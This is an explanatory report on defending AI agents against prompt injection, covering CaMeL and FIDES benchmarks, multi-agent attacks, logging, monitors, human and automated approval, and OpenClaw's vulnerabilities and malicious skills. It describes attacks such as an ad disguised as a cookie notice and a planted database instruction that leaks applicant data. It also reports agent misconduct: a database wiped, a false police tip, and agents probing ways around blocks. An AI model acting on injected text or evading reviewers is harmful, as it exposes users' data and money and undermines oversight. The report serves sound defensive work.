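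None of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded when policy checks were on. Without the checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, so hiding the text also helped. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when not under attack. The last column is a simple average of the four settings.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
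|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent subject to the same policy checks. But a company switching from an unprotected agent would have seen average task completion fall from 84% to 50%. The drop is smaller with stronger models. On the travel tasks, FIDES completed 68% with the reasoning model o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

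Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, argue that this comparison is unfair to FIDES because a careful company wouldn't let an unprotected agent act alone. If a person has to approve every consequential action, the basic agent needs 48.2 approvals to complete its tasks on AgentDojo with o3-mini. FIDES completes about as many tasks with 18.8 approvals, because it requires approval only when an action fails a policy check.

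PRUDENTIA, the successor to FIDES, gives the planning model information about the policies in advance so that it can plan around them. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the basic agent. It can also prompt a person to vouch for a whole text. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the person answers once instead of ten times, but one careless approval then covers everything in the email.

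### Harder tasks and higher costs

Both designs need more resources when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because almost anything might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) compared the plans that CaMeL's planning model writes for AgentDojo and for computer use. AgentDojo plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while computer-use plans with the researchers' improvements averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches. About half of the steps in the computer-use plans were fallbacks that a typical run never reached.

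Foerster and colleagues report that their version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the agent solved 28% of the same tasks. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step. FIDES would probably compare better on a short job such as a refund, where the history stays small.

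The computer-use tests also showed how attackers can exploit branches. Many plans include a step for closing a cookie notice. The researchers disguised an advertisement as such a notice, and the model that read the screen directed the agent to click it. The click was part of the approved plan, so control-flow integrity did not prevent it. The researchers tried checking the page's code and asking a second model, but some versions of their attacks got past both.

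### Protected agents can still mislead each other

A team of agents can lose CaMeL's guarantee even if every agent runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and an orchestrator coordinated them. They planted an instruction in the database. The orchestrator correctly treated the database agent's answer as untrusted, but put a summary of it into a written request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the request as an instruction from its user and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

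The shop's billing agent would have the same weakness if the support agent quoted the ticket in its request. Peters-Gill and colleagues solve this by separating the request into an instruction that contains nothing taken from tool results and a set of labelled values that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter enforces the separation.

On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separated messages. Separating the messages lowered success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. The method works when each agent takes instructions from only one other agent. The problem is still unsolved for teams whose agents talk as equals or share a memory.

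### What companies can use now

Microsoft made FIDES available to companies in May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, but the release does not show how many have adopted it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that most agents in use rely on a defensive prompt or a handmade list of permitted actions.

Google Cloud's agent platform instead checks each proposed tool call against the user's intent and rules written in plain language, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Such rules are easier to write than label policies. But if a language model interprets them, an attacker may be able to mislead the model, so the check doesn't offer the same kind of guarantee.

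Ordinary code may be enough for narrow risks. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) presents a design for agents that can issue refunds and change databases. The design's gateway enforces transaction limits, so it can block a $10,000 refund however persuasive the request, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*. The gateway also looks for known jailbreak patterns, which an attacker can avoid by rewording the text.

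### Sandboxes and network limits

Companies can run MCP servers and agent-written code in a sandbox, and allow programs inside it to send data only to approved network destinations. These measures are better at containing attacks that run code than attacks that misuse a tool.

| Attack | Contained? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection in an MCP server | Mostly | The attacker's commands reach only what is inside the sandbox |
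| A package that steals passwords | Mostly | The sandbox holds few passwords, and the thief's server isn't on the list |
| A fraudulent refund | No | The agent has to be able to reach the payments server |
| Private GitHub data posted on a public project | No | The agent has to be able to reach GitHub |
| Hidden copies of emails sent by postmark-mcp | No | The server has to be able to reach Postmark |

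The protection also depends on correct settings, as the configuration error in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed.

A list of approved websites often allows too much. If an agent may contact GitHub, it may be able to post to any account there, including an attacker's. The shop is better protected if its gateway also checks the account or recipient. An approved site can also pass data on, as a Microsoft service did in EchoLeak.

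A stricter rule for web addresses would help prevent such leaks. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the agent may open only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has composed itself.

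## What can logging, monitoring and human approval catch?

A fraudulent refund can still get past narrow permissions and gateway limits if the amount is small and the order matches the ticket. Good logs let the shop reconstruct the case afterwards. Monitoring may raise an alarm while the refund is being made, and an approval step gives an employee a chance to stop it beforehand. Published tests suggest that people who approve an agent's actions one by one stop fewer harmful actions than a company might expect.

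### What a useful record contains

An investigator needs to know who asked for an action, which agent took it, which version of which tool it called, the exact arguments, the credential and the result. For the €48 refund, the gateway could write this record:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:12:07Z",
  "trace_id": "7d1e04c9",
  "requester": { "ticket": 5812, "verified_order": "A-1042" },
  "agent": { "id": "support-agent-03", "version": "2.4" },
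  "tool": {
    "server": "payments", "name": "issue_refund",
    "version": "3.1", "definition_hash": "9c1e77"
  },
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount_cents": 4800 },
  "credential": { "token_id": "tok_7f3", "scope": "refund:A-1042:4800" },
  "approval": { "employee": "E-17", "answer": "yes" },
  "result": { "status": "refunded", "hash": "51b0ad" }
}
```

The gateway takes the agent's identity from the verified token, not from the name the client sends. It logs the token's identifier instead of the token itself, because anyone who read the log could use the token. The two hashes are short fingerprints of longer text. One shows which tool description the model was working from, and the other lets an investigator check whether somebody has altered a stored copy of the result.

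The NSA recommends logging every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It advises companies to send these records to the system where their security team already collects alerts. The agency also wants logs to link actions across sessions and to flag repeated or malformed requests and failed authorisations. It found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record very little.

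Ordinary security logs record that a program started or a file changed, but not why. For Codex, OpenAI (2026) therefore also records users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests. When an alert comes in, another agent reads these records and passes its analysis to the security team.

An agent should not be able to edit its own records. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. These controls would have stopped the update agent in their scenario from clearing the firewall logs.

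### What replaced MCP's logging feature

MCP has its own logging feature, which lets a server send log messages to the client. The maintainers deprecated it in July 2026 because mature tools already did the job better, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal. They now recommend standard error, the channel programs use for diagnostic messages, for local servers, and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and traces, for structured records. The old feature has no built-in replacement but will keep working for at least twelve months, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*.

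This change reduces companies' security only slightly, because the old feature carried only what a server reported, and a malicious server could leave things out. The July version also standardised the names of the trace fields, so a single trace can follow a call beyond the MCP server to the systems behind it (Model Context Protocol (2026)).

### Why an attack can look like ordinary work

Suppose a malicious ticket makes the support agent refund the wrong order, and the agent uses a shared service account. The log will show a genuine agent, a valid credential, a permitted tool and an amount below the limit. The only sign of trouble is a mismatch between the order in the tool call and the order on the ticket, which the shop can see only if it records both. If a customer falsely claims that a kettle arrived cracked, the orders will match and the records won't reveal the fraud.

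A thief using a stolen token causes the same problem. ASD's ACSC warns that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may not notice an impostor acting under a trusted agent's identity. Some harm also happens outside the recorded call, such as the hidden copies of emails that postmark-mcp sent.

### Rules and comparisons with usual behaviour

A record is of little use until someone examines it. Claude's false police tip, for example, went undetected for two months. The simplest automatic check is a fixed rule, such as an alert when one customer receives more than three refunds in a month. Rules can also cover sequences of actions, such as an agent reading private data and then sending a message outside the company.

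Statistical methods are used to find unusual behaviour. If the support agent normally issues about 330 refunds a day, 900 would stand out, but three extra refunds would not.

*From Noise to Signal* (2026) compares these methods with language models on 75 scenarios. The logs came from ordinary computers, so the results are only a rough guide to agents.

| Method | Anomalies detected, of 51 | False alarms, of 24 normal scenarios |
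|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (Wazuh) | 16 | 1 |
| Statistical comparison (OpenSearch) | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model | 35 | 1 |
| A Llama language model | 45 | 2 |

A detector needs to read the content of agents' tool calls to detect attacks well. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on records of MCP sessions. The main measure is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Detectors that used only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, scored about 0.64. Those that used the text of arguments and responses scored at least 0.89, and the best reached 0.975.

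These scores may overstate how well the detector would work in real use. The attacked sessions all came from one model and the normal sessions from eight, so the detector could partly have learned to recognise that model's text. Zavrak removed another source of inflation, which was that the detector could recognise tasks that appeared in both training and testing. This overlap had raised the metadata score from 0.64 to 0.90. The method also runs only after a session has ended, which is too late to stop a refund.

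### Alerts when a tool's definition changes

The NSA notes that an approved MCP server can often change what it does without a new approval. Clients receive notifications of changes to a server's tool list only if they opt in (Model Context Protocol), and a hostile server could withhold them.

A gateway can itself check whether approved tools have changed. When the shop approves a tool, the gateway stores a hash of the tool's name, description and argument schema. It compares every new tool list with the stored hashes and withholds any changed tool until someone approves the new version.

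Someone still has to judge whether each change is a spelling correction or a malicious instruction. The comparison also misses changes to a server's code that don't alter its description, as happened with postmark-mcp, so the gateway should check package versions too.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model can read each proposed action in context and block it before it runs. This is more flexible than a rule but costs more to run. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a compromise in which rules choose the actions that the model reviews. The test used recorded runs of older agents on simulated office tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer.

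| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Simple rules choose what to review | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Improved rules choose what to review | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

A model used earlier mistakes to improve the rules and the reviewer's instructions. The 5.9% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it represents only four of 68 safe runs. The same system flagged 24.2% of a separate set of 33 safe runs. Some failures came from poor records. The rules missed two harmful browser clicks because the log recorded the buttons' numbers but not their text.

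### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, of which ten are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The share of alerts that are real is

10 × 0.99 / (10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

The security team would receive about 1,010 alerts a day, ten of them real. At five minutes each, checking them would take 84 hours, more than ten people's full working days. Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change this workload, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would leave only about ten false alarms a day.

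Most published tests are too small to show that a detector is good enough. The statistical method in *From Noise to Signal* raised no false alarms in 24 normal scenarios, but its true false-alarm rate could still be above 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a detector would have to process about 3,000 normal cases without a false alarm.

Companies can make each alert more likely to be a real attack by checking only risky calls or by requiring two warning signs. About 0.8% of tool calls through Anthropic's public API appear irreversible, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). At that rate, 8,000 of the million calls would appear irreversible. The table assumes that eight of the ten attacks are among them.

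| Approach | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every call | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Check only the 8,000 irreversible calls | 7.9 | 8 | 50% |
| Check every call and require two independent signals | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |

Checking only irreversible calls misses any attack that only reads data, unless a later call reveals it. The last row is too optimistic because it assumes the signals are independent, and real signals rarely are. For example, a Christmas rush could produce both an unusual number of refunds and many new customers.

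Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast check that flags suspicious actions and a slower one that reconsiders only those. The fast check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Even at 0.4%, a million harmless calls would produce 4,000 false alarms. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real tool calls, but the miss rates come from only 52 dangerous ones, so the miss rates are much less certain.

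### How well people review actions

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadline pressure and shouldn't count as evidence of what users want.

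A better test is to insert a request that people should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

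The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its product. People did better in a smaller, preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but those who approved actions by hand still let through 40.3% of overreaching actions. In the initial sample of 94 participants, permission rules written in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval by hand, though only 16 people had written such rules.

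Catch rates like these affect whether approval is worth paying for. The shop breaks even if its employee stops one wrongful refund per 48 checks. An employee who catches 13.6% of wrongful refunds would reach that point only if 15% of all refunds were wrongful. At a 60% catch rate, 3.5% would be enough. The shop could measure its own catch rate by occasionally inserting a test refund with an obvious error.

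Reviewers also need the right information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the action would do (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine even if the script contains harmful code.

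*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. An employee who sees only "refund €48.00?" can't tell whether the photo shows any damage or whether the customer has already received a refund. The shop should include the photo and the order's refund history in the approval request. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the action can be undone. Ordinary software should assemble this information, because a summary by the agent could repeat a false claim from the ticket.

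### Approving only what can't be undone

In the refund example, the agent makes four tool calls per ticket. With 10,000 refunds a month, employees would make 40,000 decisions if they had to approve every call, but 10,000 if they approved only the payments. The difference can be much larger across all of an agent's work. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and only those need approval, a thousand calls would produce eight requests.

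Asking for human approval less often could plausibly improve safety, but the evidence is indirect. Testers in Anthropic's study became less careful as requests accumulated. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and finds that sending them more actions can reduce safety. Because that result comes from a model, a company can't use it to determine how many requests its own staff can handle.

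Irreversibility also isn't a sufficient test. Reading a customer's address changes nothing, but once the agent has sent that address to a stranger, nobody can take it back. The 0.8% estimate comes from Claude judging single calls, without seeing what happened before or after. The shop could therefore sort actions into tiers:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Reading the order on the current ticket | Allow and log |
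| Changing a delivery note | Allow, and keep the old version |
| Refunding up to €100 on the current order | Automated checks |
| Refunding more than €100, or reading many customers' records | An employee's approval |
| Deleting logs or backups | Not available to the agent |

ASD's ACSC advises that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. People can also supervise without approving each step. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%.

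### What automated review has changed

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have used an automated reviewer by default, and Cursor has made a similar system the default for new users. OpenAI offers one for Codex. These systems have sharply reduced interruptions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After these rejections, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and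 that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

Evidence that automated review also improves safety is weaker. OpenAI's reviewer rejected 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks, but the test cases were synthetic, and testers found ways to mislead it. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

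Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its latest models with automated review. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result.

A reviewer's design determines which attacks it can detect. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. This makes it harder for hostile text to influence the reviewer. In the shop, however, the reviewer would receive the instruction to handle ticket 5812 and the refund call, but not the ticket itself, so it could not check whether the refund was for the right order. The shop's own software would have to supply the verified order number.

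Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user.

### Stopping and undoing actions

An agent wiped PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so an employee responding to an alert can be too late. Such actions have to be checked before they run. After a block, the agent can try a safer route, but it may also keep looking for a way around the restriction. Claude Code therefore returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

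To stop an agent completely, the shop has to end the model's loop, cancel queued work and retries, and revoke the agent's tokens. If it only ends the loop, the payments server might still process a queued refund. The shop also needs to know which steps the agent completed, so that whoever takes over doesn't send the money twice or leave the customer without a reply.

ASD's ACSC recommends building in ways to reverse an agent's actions and return to an earlier working version. To reverse a database change, the system needs to have saved the old value before the agent overwrote it. Restoring that value can erase a legitimate change that an employee made after the agent's, so the system should first check for later changes. Backups need separate credentials that the agent can't reach, or the agent may delete the backups along with the original data.

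Some actions cannot really be undone. The shop can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient has already read the first one. Delaying such actions can help. If the payments server held each refund for an hour before sending the money, an employee or a slower check could cancel it, and most customers would hardly notice the wait.

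## Does releasing agent infrastructure as open source make it safer?

The shop could buy its gateway, logs and approval steps from a vendor, or it could run open-source software, whose licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. Supporters of open source argue that outsiders find and fix flaws that a vendor would miss. Critics point out that attackers can read the same code. In theory the two effects can cancel out exactly, so whether open source makes a particular product safer depends on practical matters, such as how quickly its developers fix flaws and how many users install the fixes.

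### What "open" can mean

People call agent software "open" for at least five reasons, and each affects different risks.

| What is open | Risk that this reduces | Risk that remains or grows |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol: anyone may build software that uses it | Dependence on one company's connectors | Each developer can make new mistakes |
| The code: anyone may read and change it | Flaws that only the vendor was in a position to find | Attackers can study the code too |
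| The registry: anyone may publish in it | Dependence on the add-ons one vendor chooses to build | Malicious packages and skills |
| The hosting: a company runs the software itself | Exposure of its data to a vendor | The company has to configure and patch everything |
| The model's weights: anyone may download the numbers that determine its behaviour | Dependence on a model provider, and exposure of data to it | Users can train the safeguards away, and nobody can recall the copies |

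A product can be open in one of these ways and closed in the others. MCP is an open protocol, but many closed products use it, and the NSA's finding that security depends on each implementation applies to all of them. Self-hosting the agent software does not necessarily keep all data inside the company. If the shop sends every ticket to an outside company's model, that company still receives the customers' messages.

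Open weights are also harder to inspect than open code. A programmer can read a refund function and work out what it does, but nobody can reliably do the same with a model's billions of weights. Releasing the weights is still useful because outsiders can run the model as often as they like to test it.

### The arguments on each side

Open code lets a researcher look for flaws without the vendor's permission, and one good fix can protect everyone who uses the software. But a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which leaves users who haven't installed it worse off than before. Attackers began exploiting one Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure. A vendor that hosts its own product can update every customer at once.

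Self-hosting gives a company more control over its data. A breach at one vendor exposed more than 700 organisations when thieves took the tokens of its chat agent, Drift. If each organisation had run its own copy, the thieves would have had to break into each one separately. That protection is weaker if the copies share a flaw and are reachable from the internet, because an attacker can then automate the break-ins.

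Open source also protects users when a vendor closes down or refuses to make a change. For example, Anthropic declined to change how its MCP development kits start local programs, but any company could change its own copy. But few companies have staff who could maintain that copy for years, and many open-source projects have only a handful of maintainers. The abandoned MCP servers that coding agents still install are open source, but nobody has fixed them.

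Critics also object that anyone can remove the safeguards from open software. This matters a lot for model weights, since a model's safeguards are partly there to stop its own user from doing harm, but it matters less for agent infrastructure. The shop's approval step protects the shop from its own agent, and an attacker who deletes it from a private copy gains no access to the shop's payments. The more likely problem is that an employee switches the step off to save time, which people also do in closed products.

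If developers discover a serious flaw after an open-source release, they can withdraw the official download but not the copies people have already made. Those copies also let users keep the software if a vendor wants to withdraw it.

### Anderson's model

People disagree mainly about whether access to the code helps attackers or defenders more. The computer scientist Ross Anderson examined this question in his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, using a standard model of how software becomes more reliable as people test it.

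Suppose a program has many bugs, and a single random test triggers bug *i* with a small probability *pᵢ*. The chance that the bug has escaped *t* tests is about exp(−*pᵢt*). If developers fix every bug they find, the chance that the next test triggers one of the remaining bugs is

Σ *pᵢ* exp(−*pᵢt*) ≈ *K*/*t*

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Early tests remove the bugs that are easiest to find, so each further hour of testing achieves less. Roughly speaking, a program needs 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours without a failure.

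Now suppose the code is secret, which makes every bug λ times harder to find, for testers and attackers alike. Each *pᵢ* becomes *pᵢ*/λ, and the formula becomes

Σ (*pᵢ*/λ) exp(−*pᵢt*/λ) ≈ (1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*

The λ cancels because secrecy slows defenders and attackers by the same factor. If *K* = 1, λ = 4 and the code gets 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw in open code. If the code is secret, the defenders' 10,000 hours achieve only as much as 2,500 hours with the source. An attacker with the source could then find a flaw in about 2,500 hours, but one without it takes four times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

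If a vendor's own testers had the source code and attackers did not, the attacker's chance per test would be *K*/(λ*t*), a quarter of the open-source figure in this example. Anderson replied that a vendor has perhaps dozens of testers with access to the source code, while tens of thousands of outside users test a pre-release version without it. The outsiders' testing soon outweighs the vendor's, so the advantage disappears.

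Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the argument, lists the assumptions. There must be enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs must be independent of one another, people must find them at random, and developers must fix each one immediately. Anderson didn't think real software meets these conditions. The theorem is useful because we can look for differences between open and closed software where its assumptions fail.

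### Where the assumptions fail

Developers often take a long time to fix flaws. IBM, for instance, fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's group once gave a vendor nine months before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing over which department was to blame. Open code helps defenders here because an outsider can write the fix. But Anderson also observed that most network attacks at the time used flaws that already had a patch, and in those cases the delay was due to users who had not installed it.

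New code has had the least testing, so it tends to contain most of the bugs that are easy to find. Publishing the source helps attackers see which parts are new. This should matter more for agent software, which changes quickly, than for mature programs.

Secrecy can also leave many flaws undiscovered. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had studied them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

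Anderson's later paper makes only one numerical comparison, and it is rough. Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, though Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it. The model would therefore predict that Windows would be much more reliable. Anderson inferred that better code or more effective testing helped Linux make up the difference. That is plausible, but the number of reported vulnerabilities also depends on who is looking for them and what the vendor discloses. Anderson called for studies of code that had split into an open and a closed version, which would be a much better test.

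### AI that finds vulnerabilities

AI makes testing cheaper for everyone, but it does not speed up every part of the process equally. In June 2026, the security company Trail of Bits and OpenAI started a programme that pairs engineers and AI models with open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs found across 19 projects in the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes. By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases:

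| Stage | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, no patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written, maintainers haven't yet accepted it | 207 | 10% |
| Patch accepted | 472 | 23% |

These projects had professional help writing patches, so a project that receives only the reports would presumably fix fewer bugs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that discovery alone doesn't protect users. In terms of Anderson's model, AI has raised the number of tests, *t*, and the assumption that developers fix bugs at once has become less realistic.

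Anderson gives the extreme example of a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker can use any of them, and needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours testing has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the same bug as the attacker.

Suppose AI now lets both sides test a thousand times as fast. The defender's million hours of testing then achieve what a billion did before, enough to find 63% of the bugs. Finding one of the remaining bugs would take an attacker 2,700 hours without AI, but takes less than three with it. If the defender tests for ten times as long, only about 45 bugs remain, and an attacker with AI needs about 22,000 hours to find one. Very thorough testing therefore protects far better than moderate testing, but only if somebody fixes the nearly one million bugs it finds.

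AI may also weaken Anderson's argument that a closed vendor's advantage will disappear, which assumes that outside testers far outnumber the vendor's own. A vendor that runs AI models on its secret source code can do as much testing as thousands of people, while attackers still work without the source. But AI probably also helps attackers analyse programs without the source, which would reduce λ, the added difficulty of finding bugs that way. An open-source project with a rich sponsor can match the vendor's testing, unlike one run by two volunteers.

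Maintainers' time has become the scarcest resource. According to OpenClaw's creator, the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 because so many sounded technical but described nothing exploitable. Some maintainers in the Trail of Bits programme say they also receive many such reports. One says that other AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Trail of Bits chose these comments for a page that promotes its work, but they are consistent with the experience of OpenClaw's maintainers, who had to deal with over a thousand reports in under four months.

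### OpenClaw's launch and early flaws

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own computer, where it can read files and run commands. It takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger, a programmer based in Austria, started it as a weekend project under an earlier name. The first code appeared on 25 November 2025. By mid-February it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark (Willison, 2026).

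In late January, researchers at DepthFirst discovered a flaw in how OpenClaw connects to its gateway, the component that passes messages to the agent. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (June 2026) explains that OpenClaw accepted the gateway's address from a web link and connected to it without asking, so an attacker only needed someone to click a malicious link. Version 2026.1.29 fixed this. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported no confirmed widespread exploitation.

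In March, Western Australia's government security centre warned of six more flaws, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 (WASOC, *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The centre had no reports of attacks on the state's own networks.

AISLE, a company that sells AI for finding vulnerabilities, found flaws in OpenClaw by inspecting its code for a couple of weeks. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, credits the company with 15 of the 73 flaws disclosed by mid-February, all of them patched. The worst let a voice caller with no caller ID get past the list of approved numbers and reach the agent. Most of the others also let someone bypass a check on who may use the agent. AISLE could do this only because the code was public, but an attacker with a similar tool could have found the same flaws and kept quiet.

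Other problems came from how people ran the software. OpenClaw is meant to be private to its user, but many people put it on the open internet. The available counts differ widely:

- Censys found 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January, according to SecurityWeek.
- Two weeks later, Fort cited more than 42,000, of which 93% were vulnerable in their default configuration.
- *ASTELD* (2026), a study of the project, cites about 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, more than 30,000 with material risks and more than 15,000 that attackers could take over by known methods.

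These figures are second-hand and can't all use the same definitions, because according to one account 93% of installations are vulnerable, while according to another about 3% are directly exploitable. A reachable installation may also require a login. Even by the lowest estimate, thousands of computers are open to attack, but publishing the source code didn't expose them. A closed program that people install themselves could have the same problem.

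### Malicious skills

OpenClaw's users can add skills from ClawHub, a marketplace where anyone can publish. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. The skills looked like tools for tasks such as cryptocurrency trading, and their documentation persuaded users to install malware. Because the attackers mainly deceived people, a model that resists prompt injection would not have solved the problem.

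Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. One campaign was responsible for 335 of them, which shows how easily one group could add malicious skills to an unguarded marketplace. The 12% figure doesn't measure what share of skill authors were malicious or how many people installed the skills.

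In February, OpenClaw began scanning every published skill with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Its marketplace, ClawHub, computes a fingerprint of the skill's files and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If the files are new, a language model reads the skill's instructions and scripts and summarises what they do. ClawHub approves skills rated benign, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily.

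According to the announcement, scanning won't catch everything, since a skill can contain plain-language instructions to do something harmful without containing any malware. The scanner also raises false alarms. In one month of spring 2026, the team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation cases, and about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. NVIDIA and Tencent have since added their own scanners, according to the index of OpenClaw's blog. More scanners should catch more malware, but each can add false alarms that people have to resolve.

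### The security programme

Also in early 2026, OpenClaw announced a security programme consisting of a public threat model, a public list of planned defences, a manual review of the whole codebase and a formal process for handling vulnerability reports. The project aims to fix critical flaws within seven days and high-severity ones within 30. It gives low priority to reports that lack a way to reproduce the flaw, evidence of harm or a suggested fix.

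Between 10 January and 30 April, OpenClaw's maintainers received 1,309 security reports through GitHub, or about 12 a day. They published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that reporters had marked critical. Steinberger says that some merely observed that the agent runs commands, which is its purpose. The share closed as invalid depends on what the maintainers count as a flaw.

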